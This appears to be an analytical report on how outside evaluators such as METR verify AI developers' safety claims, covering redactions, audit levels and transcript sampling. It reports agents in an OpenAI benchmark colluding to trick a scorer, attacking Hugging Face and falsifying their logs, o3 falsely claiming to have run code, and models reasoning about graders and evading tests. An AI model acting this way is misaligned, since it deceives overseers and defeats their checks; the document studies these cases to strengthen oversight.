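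In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast the AI Futures Project released on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's verdict to estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7x as fast. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer of 1.72x, since 80% of the 0.9 increase in the index trend is 0.72. The same calculation for METR's wider range gives about 1.2x to 2.6x.

In August, even Kokotajlo's model, which predicted the fastest progress in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They called METR's report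 the biggest influence on this change.

Their main model, adjusted to match the 1.7x figure, gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's graph of the share of its R&D that AI had automated pointed to late 2027, and self-reported productivity gains pointed to mid-2028. The dates are fairly close, but nearly all of them depend on METR's verdict or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement partly comes from counting one source several times.

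None of the people who wrote about METR's report in these pieces had used the redacted evidence. They had the public chart and METR's word:

| Author | Evidence used | Caveats kept | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Public index and METR's verdict | The redactions; doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share | The earlier period became "the previous twelve months" |
| Mowshowitz | Public index, METR's verdict and Anthropic's earlier estimates | The redactions; wide uncertainty | The range of 1.3x to 3x became a confidence interval |
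| Lifland and colleagues | METR's verdict, plus Anthropic's data on productivity and automation | The range of 1.3x to 3x; "if they're right" | "Well-specified tasks" became "AI progress" |

Mowshowitz's change looks small, but METR had said only that such figures would not surprise it, which is much looser than giving a calculated interval.

Even a short text can include caveats. In a few paragraphs, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) mentions the redactions, the range of 1.1 to 2.9, the drop to 1.4 when other developers are included, and the focus on tasks with clear answers. Lorica still considered the central finding significant.

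### Other explanations for the same chart

Some readers accepted the trend but doubted the cause. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the most capable models had already started improving about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI found the same acceleration and linked it to reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. According to nostalgebraist, most of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's public scores began improving faster, by a similar amount, only in late 2025.

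So perhaps Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later than OpenAI. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because AI agents were not good enough then. If OpenAI could double its pace without much help from AI, a similar doubling at Anthropic is not good evidence that AI helped much there.

METR partly agreed, since it thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later. The public chart cannot settle this, because OpenAI's faster trend also lasted after 2024. METR's reasons for crediting AI might settle it, but Anthropic redacted them.

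Another possibility is that Anthropic made one big jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the previous trend. An early analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, took the acceleration on Anthropic's index to be about 3x, from a published range of 1.86x to 4.28x. It also warned that the jump might be temporary if it came from an unusually large model, and that Anthropic might optimise more for its internal benchmarks. A temporary jump would matter much less to forecasters, because they extrapolate from the slope.

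METR considered a single jump less likely after seeing scores from newer, unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and agreed that a jump alone did not fit, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63x as steep as before fitted quite well. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but forecasters would be extending a slower trend than 1.9x.

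### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google DeepMind initially said it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

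If that is right, the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how fast research moves. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both let AI write most of their code, but only Anthropic's index showed a clear acceleration.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account in an interview reported by The News International. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

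Both statements could be true. AI's contribution may have grown between the two, or AI may be doing a lot of the work needed to keep progress at its earlier pace as good ideas become harder to find. Outsiders can't tell which is right, and METR's study covered only Anthropic. Google DeepMind's steady index warrants as much caution as Anthropic's steep one, since each company measured itself.

### "They told you so"

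Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was surprised that the outside review's findings surprised anyone. He said people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that progress was speeding up, and the review showed they were right. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7x in a card for one of its Haiku models. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz thought people who changed their minds a lot in November had made a mistake earlier.

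I think this is largely right about the direction, which is a reason not to treat every unpublished claim as marketing. In August, Anthropic's public wording was less dramatic than its private estimate. We would expect the opposite from a company trying to exaggerate its progress.

But METR supported only some of the insiders' claims. Its conclusion is close to Anthropic's estimates of overall progress, but doesn't confirm that staff were 4x or 12x as productive. Anthropic itself had warned that 8x as much code doesn't mean 8x the productivity. Someone who trusted insiders in general would not have known which number to believe.

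METR also worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with Anthropic's staff. It judged that evidence independently and was willing to contradict the company, as it had done in May. Its agreement is therefore stronger evidence than another employee's, but weaker than a separate measurement would be. Outsiders who doubted the early figures may still have been reasonable. In May METR had given specific reasons why the published survey was weak evidence, and a later finding that research had sped up does not make the survey stronger evidence.

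## What third-party evaluators verify and what they take on trust

METR's verdict on Anthropic's research carried weight because METR had worked inside the company. Most outside reviews involve much less access. An evaluator may test a model through an interface, read the developer's report, visit to investigate an incident, or work alongside staff for months. The developer may have the right to cut the evaluator's text or block its publication. To judge how much a review adds to the developer's claims, readers need to know what access the evaluator had and what control the developer had over the text and its publication.

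### Testing a model through an interface

In the simplest kind of review, the evaluator sends tasks to a model and scores the responses. This can verify claims about what the model can do and, with enough runs, how often it misbehaves, but not most claims about training.

An evaluator doesn't need the developer's help to test a model that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports going back to 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and free to download.

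Evaluators who test a closed model before release have to trust the developer about things such as whether the model was trained on tasks similar to the tests and whether the public will get the version they tested.

The model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model capable of deception might behave well during an evaluation and differently after release. Evaluators mainly catch this by reading the model's chain of thought, which they can do only if the developer lets them. More capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have detected a test.

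METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. This let METR test models unavailable to the public and read what those models wrote during the tests.

Even then, an evaluator who tests only the model may underestimate the agent that the company uses. Developers usually run an agent inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI hosting company Hugging Face, warns that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

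### Reading the developer's report

An evaluator who reads a risk report can check whether its evidence supports the conclusion. This catches mistakes such as the miscounted survey answer that METR (2026) found in Anthropic's February report.

Evaluators often see more than the public does. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided an unredacted report with five passages that the public version leaves out. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions from METR about specific parts of the report.

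The evaluator gets the facts from the developer. Suppose a company writes that it searched its records and found no sign of sabotage. A reviewer can ask how it searched and whether the search would have found anything, but cannot tell from the report whether somebody searched the wrong folder. METR said the practices used in its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report would not be robust to a developer trying to game the process.

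Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied even more heavily on the company's account in a more recent review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October), which covers the August 2026 report. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, but none to their conclusions.

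A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the developer vetoes three of the critical ones. Readers then see seven reviews, 86% of them favourable, when the true share was 60%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and it has tolerated some blunt criticism from METR. But if a developer can block a review without the public finding out, readers can't rule out this kind of selection.

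### Visiting to investigate: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises for a total of six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on contract for METR. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

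The investigators found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, whereas earlier public accounts had suggested that one or two were responsible. The 700 belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and they worked together to find a way to trick the automatic scorer. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A developer that checks its agents one at a time could easily miss a plan that hundreds of them share, so this calls for a different response than a single misbehaving agent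 would.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own logs in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had cheated.

Falsified logs are a problem for outside review in general, because a full transcript is usually the best evidence of what a model did. Even if OpenAI honestly handed over every file it had, the investigators would still have read some false records. Evaluators may need a second set of records that the agents cannot access, such as logs from the computers the agents were using.

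#### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They had seven specific questions to answer. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI also supplied the data. The investigators had planned one two-day visit, but they had questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and the company invited them back for two more days. After they noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and provided a fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

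If the investigators had published after the first visit, they might have misunderstood who was coordinating whom. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and the investigators first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. A later agent with a similar name had handed out hundreds of assignments and helped to organise much of the cheating.

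METR reported that the datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. There was also far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In one case the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, though the investigators found no specific evidence that it had played this down on purpose.

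The investigators also could not run the internal model mainly involved. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they could not change the conditions and see whether the same model would do it again.

Critics of the terms thought the team was too small and the scope far too narrow. They asked why OpenAI had left out the compromise of its own systems, and why the investigators could not consider whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Some wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that official plane crash investigators have.

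These are fair criticisms of the terms, and they limit what the investigation can show. It provides good evidence about what happened on the message board that week, but not that OpenAI's agents behaved well in other weeks or that the company has fixed the problem. Still, when the investigators reported gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them more, which a company trying to hide the scale of the attack would probably not have done.

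#### Did the developer hand over everything?

The investigators could count the agents on the message board themselves, but they could not be sure they had all the relevant files. Whether a set of files is complete is one of the hardest things for a visiting evaluator to check, partly because the developer may not know either.

Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them. It dated from January, so it had already happened when Rep. Casar's office asked whether the three known incidents were the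 only ones.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Outsiders still have to trust that result, but METR's request had exposed one error before METR read anything. A developer may check its records more carefully when it has to prepare them for somebody else.

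### Working inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and their access was similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

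Anthropic wants evaluators to see material it considers too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to release, and then to publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can share. The company aims to "close the gap" between its own understanding and that of its evaluators.

This kind of access can help evaluators verify claims they otherwise couldn't. An embedded evaluator could, for instance, check whether graders received the chain of thought during a training run, compare a published figure with the records behind it, or ask the person who ran a test why they left out a result. Evaluators who work in the building may also hear about problems that nobody thought to put in a report.

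Evaluators can also attack the safeguards. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for its internal agents. METR reports that the tester found several new vulnerabilities. A company's claim that its monitoring works is much more credible if an outsider has tried to get past it and the company has fixed the weaknesses they found.

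Embedded evaluators depend on the company keeping accurate records, and they may need permission to see particular files, as METR did in its eleven-week study of Anthropic's research. Six people cannot follow everything that thousands of agents do, so they have to choose what to examine and will often need company staff to tell them where to look.

### What the developer can remove

Developers have attached quite different terms to these reviews, even within a few months:

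| Review in 2026 | What METR used | The developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Internal models and raw chains of thought | Companies could withdraw or redact, but had no right to approve the final report |
| Hugging Face investigation, published 26 August | Messages, about 1,300 transcripts and talks with staff | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
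| Misalignment review, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| Acceleration study, published 5 November | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Employee-like access, announced 15 October | Internal tools | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can redact within set categories |

The October review came out five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, but was done under the old terms. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they had agreed to do the work before the announcement and did not have the new level of access. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

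The loss of the veto is a clear improvement, because Anthropic can no longer suppress a whole review. The limit on redactions is harder to assess, because EconoTimes reports that Anthropic itself decides whether material falls within the agreed categories. If one category is "commercially sensitive information", it could cover most of what outsiders want to know about training. When METR published its acceleration study in November, Anthropic could still redact "any non-public information", possibly because the study had started in August. METR's largest study of the company therefore doesn't show how the narrower right works in practice.

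#### How a redaction statement works

METR briefly states at the top of these reviews whether the developer redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. The developer has to agree to this before the work starts, since otherwise it could redact the statement too.

For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first agreed that METR and Redwood Research could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The two sides then tried to agree on wording for each redaction. To cover any cases where they failed, the investigators reported in the statement at the top that OpenAI had not removed anything important that the text does not describe.

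Readers can see some of the cuts in that text. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations to protect intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages. They put paraphrases in curly brackets and anything they were unsure how to interpret in angle brackets, so readers can tell the models' words from METR's.

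Several of METR's other statements were equally reassuring. For the four-company pilot, METR wrote that nothing important was missing except where the report noted it. For the automated research section of Anthropic's August report, METR described every redaction important to its conclusions. For the acceleration study, however, METR stated that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Without that statement, readers might have assumed that the published chart was METR's main evidence.

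A redaction statement partly solves the problem of silence, because outsiders learn from it that the evidence exists and that somebody independent has read it. They still don't know whether the evidence supports the company's claim unless the evaluator says so.

When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it also assessed whether Anthropic's five redactions were justified. Its four criteria included how much the redactions covered and whether the missing text was material to the argument. This check is useful because a developer has to defend each cut to someone who has read the original.

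An evaluator can only report the removal of material it has seen. If a developer never hands over an embarrassing file, there is nothing to redact, and METR could truthfully write that no redactions were made. The October review had no redactions and the acceleration study had many, but that doesn't show the October review was the better check, since it was based only on Anthropic's own report.

### How much assurance each review gives

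Readers could compare reviews more easily if evaluators used a common scale, such as the one Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in January in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Like Peter Wildeford, they object to companies evaluating themselves, but they don't think publishing more is enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to see the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

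AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are a four-level scale for audits of AI companies. At lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company and mostly examines a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and looks at the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and how it makes safety decisions.

- *AAL-1* was the peak of existing practice when the paper came out. The authors recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
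- *AAL-2* requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. The authors see this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- *AAL-3* and *AAL-4* are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's 2026 reviews have no official levels, but they can be roughly placed from their descriptions. The October misalignment review is at AAL-1 at best, since it took all its facts from one company document. The Hugging Face investigators had much better evidence, including raw transcripts, but only for a single incident whose boundaries OpenAI had drawn. Their investigation was deeper than AAL-1 but much narrower than AAL-2.

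Employee-like access comes closest to AAL-2, but whether it reaches that level depends on how METR can use it. If METR can choose its own questions and inspect the original records, it will rely much less on what Anthropic tells it. The access will make little difference if METR mostly studies questions and datasets that Anthropic has selected.

None of these reviews could rule out deliberate deception, but this matters less because the errors in the cases so far look accidental. An evaluator with ordinary access might well have caught Anthropic's faulty reward code by asking to see what the graders received. Even if a determined liar could defeat AAL-2, it could be enough to find many mistakes of this kind.

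Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks. They propose that each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold. The October review assessed a report on events up to 15 July, but by the time it came out, 14 weeks later, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. The review may have been right about the July models, but readers in October probably cared more about the new one.

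Some of the many authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain influence if developers adopted the paper's proposals. But the proposals would also constrain evaluators, because the authors want a body to audit them, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

### Who the evaluators depend on

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this problem by relying mainly on donations, accepting no money from AI companies, and turning down donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It also has a policy on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes similar policies at another evaluator.

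METR accepts a lot of free model use. The $400,000 of credits in the Hugging Face investigation probably cost OpenAI much less to provide, and METR could not have spent them on salaries. The credits are still valuable to a non-profit, and an evaluator that had to pay full price could run fewer tests.

Access matters more than credits for an evaluator's independence. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this test. It is harder to see how any evaluator could meet the operational part, because studying Anthropic's internal records requires Anthropic's permission.

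In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledged that it relies on good working relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this influenced some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's feedback on structure, emphasis and tone, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

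The footnote is an admission against interest, so there is good reason to believe it. It suggests that readers can rely on METR's report for facts, such as how many agents took part, more than for its emphasis. Readers should be cautious about using that emphasis to judge how alarmed to be, because the authors were also considering whether they would be invited back.

Gyges (2026) goes much further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. To show the closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI developers. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing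 would normally have to step aside.

METR's record is some evidence against the first charge. METR told Anthropic in May that the company's risk report did not support its conclusion, and in November that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. But friends can criticise each other, and social ties may have subtler effects, such as making an evaluator quicker to believe that an error was innocent.

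Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor. The bad publicity may be enough to deter Anthropic in ordinary circumstances, but is less likely to be when a finding threatens something very valuable, such as a major release. Anthropic has said it will propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, with a target date of 15 December 2026.

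The field is also small. Greenblatt criticised developers' statements about training while at Redwood Research, helped investigate OpenAI, and supplied a private estimate used in a forecast of AI progress. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. Cotra investigated OpenAI for METR and wrote one of the most detailed public analyses of METR's study of Anthropic. Readers who find METR, Redwood Research and a forecaster in agreement may therefore be hearing from fewer independent people than they think. The overlap is not improper, and few people have the necessary expertise.

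Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and requiring people to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. They also suggest standard terms to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Each developer currently negotiates its own terms, so an evaluator that insists on publishing without redactions may not get the job.

### When an evaluator's name does too much

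"METR reviewed it" sounds like one kind of assurance, but it can mean anything from reading a document to eleven weeks of work inside the company. A small calculation shows how far this can mislead. For a safety claim to be well supported, the developer's facts must be right and its reasoning must be sound. Suppose a reader gives the facts a 90% chance of being right and the reasoning an 80% chance, and treats the two as independent. The chance that the claim is well supported is then:

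0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

An evaluator now reads the report and confirms the reasoning is sound. If the evaluator never makes mistakes about reasoning, the figure rises to 90%. That is a worthwhile gain, but the remaining 10% is doubt about what the evaluator did not check. A reader who assumes the review covered everything will treat the claim as certain.

Early on, some people mistakenly believed that METR had official oversight of the leading developers and would speak up if anything alarming happened. Anyone reassured by this was relying on a check that did not exist. METR corrected the misunderstanding in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which explained that it had only piloted "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" with companies and did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

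Evaluators have since found several ways to limit what their name on a review implies. Jurkovic and colleagues stated at the top of their review that they had used only Anthropic's report. METR also judges a company's conclusion separately from the evidence for it. In May, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but not the evidence. When Anthropic planned changes to that risk report, METR published an updated review but kept the original online and recommended reading that version, because it described the report as METR had first received it.

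The Hugging Face investigators were similarly careful about facts they had learned from OpenAI. For example, the agents had feared that the scorer would read their transcripts. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had never built such a check, but they introduced the claim with "our understanding is," so an attentive reader can tell that they were probably relying on the company.

These precautions only help people who read the review. OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on METR's investigation, but METR had not seen the report before it was published, and the investigation's scope did not include confirming its claims. Someone who knows only that METR investigated the attack could easily assume that METR had approved OpenAI's account.

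Vague claims also limit what any evaluator can verify. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An evaluator can count how many agents joined an attack, but if a company claims that its risk is "low", the evaluator can only offer a second opinion, and two experts may mean different things by the word.

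## What developers could publish: sample transcripts and the record around them

Developers could publish transcripts so that outsiders can check some claims directly. How much this helps depends on how developers choose the transcripts and what else they publish with them. A long argument about OpenAI's model o3, which began with a few snippets of text, shows why.

### The argument over o3's strange wording

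In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a paper on scheming, in which a model secretly works towards something its developers or users would not want. The paper included some odd snippets of o3's chain of thought. The blogger 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, quotes one containing the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

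Some writers drew broad conclusions from snippets like this. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen compared o3's wording with the history of English. Old English changed slowly because people still had to understand each other. A chain of thought can produce a correct answer without anyone understanding it, so Andresen thought its language could drift much faster. Andresen acknowledged that OpenAI's later models were more readable and that Claude and Gemini mostly wrote plain English. But readers could not tell from a few snippets whether o3 wrote like this constantly or once in a thousand runs.

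In 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong doubted that models were inventing a new language. The writer studied DeepSeek V3.2, whose reasoning anyone can read. When this model solved logic puzzles about animals, it began to abbreviate their names. Saving space doesn't seem to explain this, because "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but would have taken 89 with the words written out. The model also sometimes wrote a wrong Chinese character that sounds the same as the right one, a typical mistake for a person typing by sound. The writer concluded that the model was imitating people's hurried notes.

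o3's wording was much stranger. In the comments below the post, one participant suspected that readers were seeing only the oddest one in a thousand of its chains of thought. Someone else cited word counts from the 2025 paper, which showed that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The odd words were also more common when o3 answered questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, than in the tests for scheming. The first participant conceded the point but noted that somebody had still picked the examples readers saw.

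A count settled in one exchange a question that the snippets had left open. It had been in the paper all along, but people had mostly shared the snippets.

A ratio can also mislead, because a word that is extremely rare online can be thousands of times as common in a chain of thought and still hardly ever appear there. OpenAI's March 2026 post on metagaming (reasoning about graders and monitors) therefore gave some rates per 1,000 tokens. The model used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. In one test, it used the word this way about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. OpenAI also counted how often words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" referred to whoever was overseeing the model, and linked to several full transcripts.

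The participants still disagreed about the cause. One researcher who had worked on the paper argued that reinforcement learning makes the meanings of words drift unless the developer prevents it. Others replied that no other company's models wrote like o3, even though some had probably had more of this training. The researcher answered that those companies might have trained their models to keep their reasoning readable. An opponent asked what evidence could count against this view if strange wording supported it and plain wording was taken to mean only that the developer had hidden its countermeasures.

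The question was fair, but the countermeasures were plausible, since Anthropic had admitted to accidentally training on its models' reasoning. More transcripts might have settled a side dispute about how readable the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model was, but to establish the cause, both sides needed to know how each company had trained its models.

The participants also disagreed about whether the odd words did anything useful. In 2025, 1a3orn had suggested testing this by removing the words. The model's answers should get much worse if the words are part of its thinking, but change little if they are a meaningless habit that training happened to reward. Outsiders can try this on an open model, but OpenAI does not let users edit o3's chain of thought.

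### Transcripts that outsiders produce

Outsiders can sometimes make their own transcripts. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3. Human testers and AI agents held more than 1,000 conversations with the model, and Transluce then used software to search the transcripts for surprising behaviour. The model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so, and it tended to invent elaborate justifications when challenged.

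Transluce knew how many conversations it had and how it had produced them, so it could count the false claims without relying on OpenAI's choice of examples. But its agents were trying to provoke problems, so its counts don't show how often o3 misled ordinary users. Only OpenAI has a record of ordinary use. Transluce also could not see o3's chain of thought, so it had to guess why o3 made these claims.

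### What makes a sample informative

A developer with millions of transcripts can publish only a small share of them. Readers can learn a lot from that share if the developer does the following:

- *States the population.* "All coding runs by this model in September" is a population. "Typical runs" is not, because the developer decides what is typical.
- *Gives the total.* A failure rate of 1% means 100 failures in 10,000 runs and a million failures in 100 million.
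- *Selects at random.* Every transcript in the population must have the same chance of selection, or a known one.
- *Publishes each transcript in full.* The prompt and the tool calls can change what a striking line means. Anyone who had read the whole log of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker would have seen the researcher's hint.
- *Fixes the rules for exclusion beforehand.* If a developer withholds 15 of 300 transcripts and the other 285 are clean, all 15 might contain the failure, which would be 5% of the sample.

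Ideally, an outsider draws the sample. The developer can make a numbered list of all its transcripts and publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the list. An evaluator then picks numbers from the list using a random source that neither side controls, such as the next national lottery draw. Because the developer published the hash first, it can't rearrange the list after the draw. It could still leave transcripts off the list, so the evaluator should compare the total with another record, such as the bills for computing power.

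OpenAI has published some figures of roughly the right kind. Its reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of replies from ChatGPT. These figures are valuable because they come from real use, but OpenAI did not give the sample sizes alongside them. If the 0.01% came from one case in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could easily be five times as high, but if it came from 100 cases in a million, the true rate is probably within about 20% of the estimate. The reviewers also checked only what OpenAI had already flagged, so the figures leave out any metagaming that the flagging missed.

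### How much 300 transcripts can show

Suppose a developer claims that its model rarely lies to users about whether its code works. It publishes 300 random transcripts, and none contains such a lie. If the model actually lied in 1% of runs, the chance of drawing 300 clean transcripts would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

If the true rate were higher, the chance would be even smaller, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean transcripts gives approximately this upper limit.

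The same arithmetic shows how many transcripts a reader needs to have a good chance of seeing a problem. If a behaviour occurs in 3% of runs, the chance that 100 random transcripts contain at least one example is:

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

Rarer behaviour takes far more reading:

| Random transcripts | Upper limit on the rate if none shows the behaviour (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs | Chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs |
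|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% | 95% |

None of this works with hand-picked transcripts, which show almost nothing about how common a behaviour is. A developer with 100,000 transcripts could publish 300 clean ones even if its model lied in 99% of them, because 1,000 would still be clean. A critic with the same records could publish 300 transcripts containing lies even if the model lied in only 0.3% of them. Hand-picked examples can still prove that a behaviour occurs and help readers understand what a developer means by a label.

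The calculation also assumes that readers spot every lie and that the transcripts are independent. If readers notice only half the lies, the limit for 300 clean transcripts doubles to about 2%. If the transcripts come from 30 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the model behaves much the same way on every attempt at a task, readers may learn little more from them than from 30 transcripts. The limit would then be close to 10%.

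Random samples are a poor way to find very rare, serious incidents. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly have missed them all, and an upper limit of 1% on the incident rate would still have allowed for about 4.8 million incidents. A developer has to search all its records for events like these. Outsiders can then test the search by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

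### A disclosure for one claim

The following example shows what a developer could publish to support a single claim. The developer, the model and all the numbers are invented.

- *Exact wording.* "In coding work for our own engineers in September 2026, Model X reported that tests had passed when they had not in about 0.4% of runs." The claim does not cover customers' use of the model or other kinds of dishonesty.
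- *Models and dates.* The released version of Model X, from 1 to 30 September 2026. The claim does not cover earlier snapshots.
- *Method.* Two members of staff read each sampled transcript alongside the computer's own record of the tests. Neither saw the other's verdict, and a third person settled disagreements. The developer publishes the instructions they followed. It also reports that it tried an automatic count first, which gave 0.2%, and dropped it because it missed obvious cases.
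- *Totals.* Model X completed 412,000 runs in this period.
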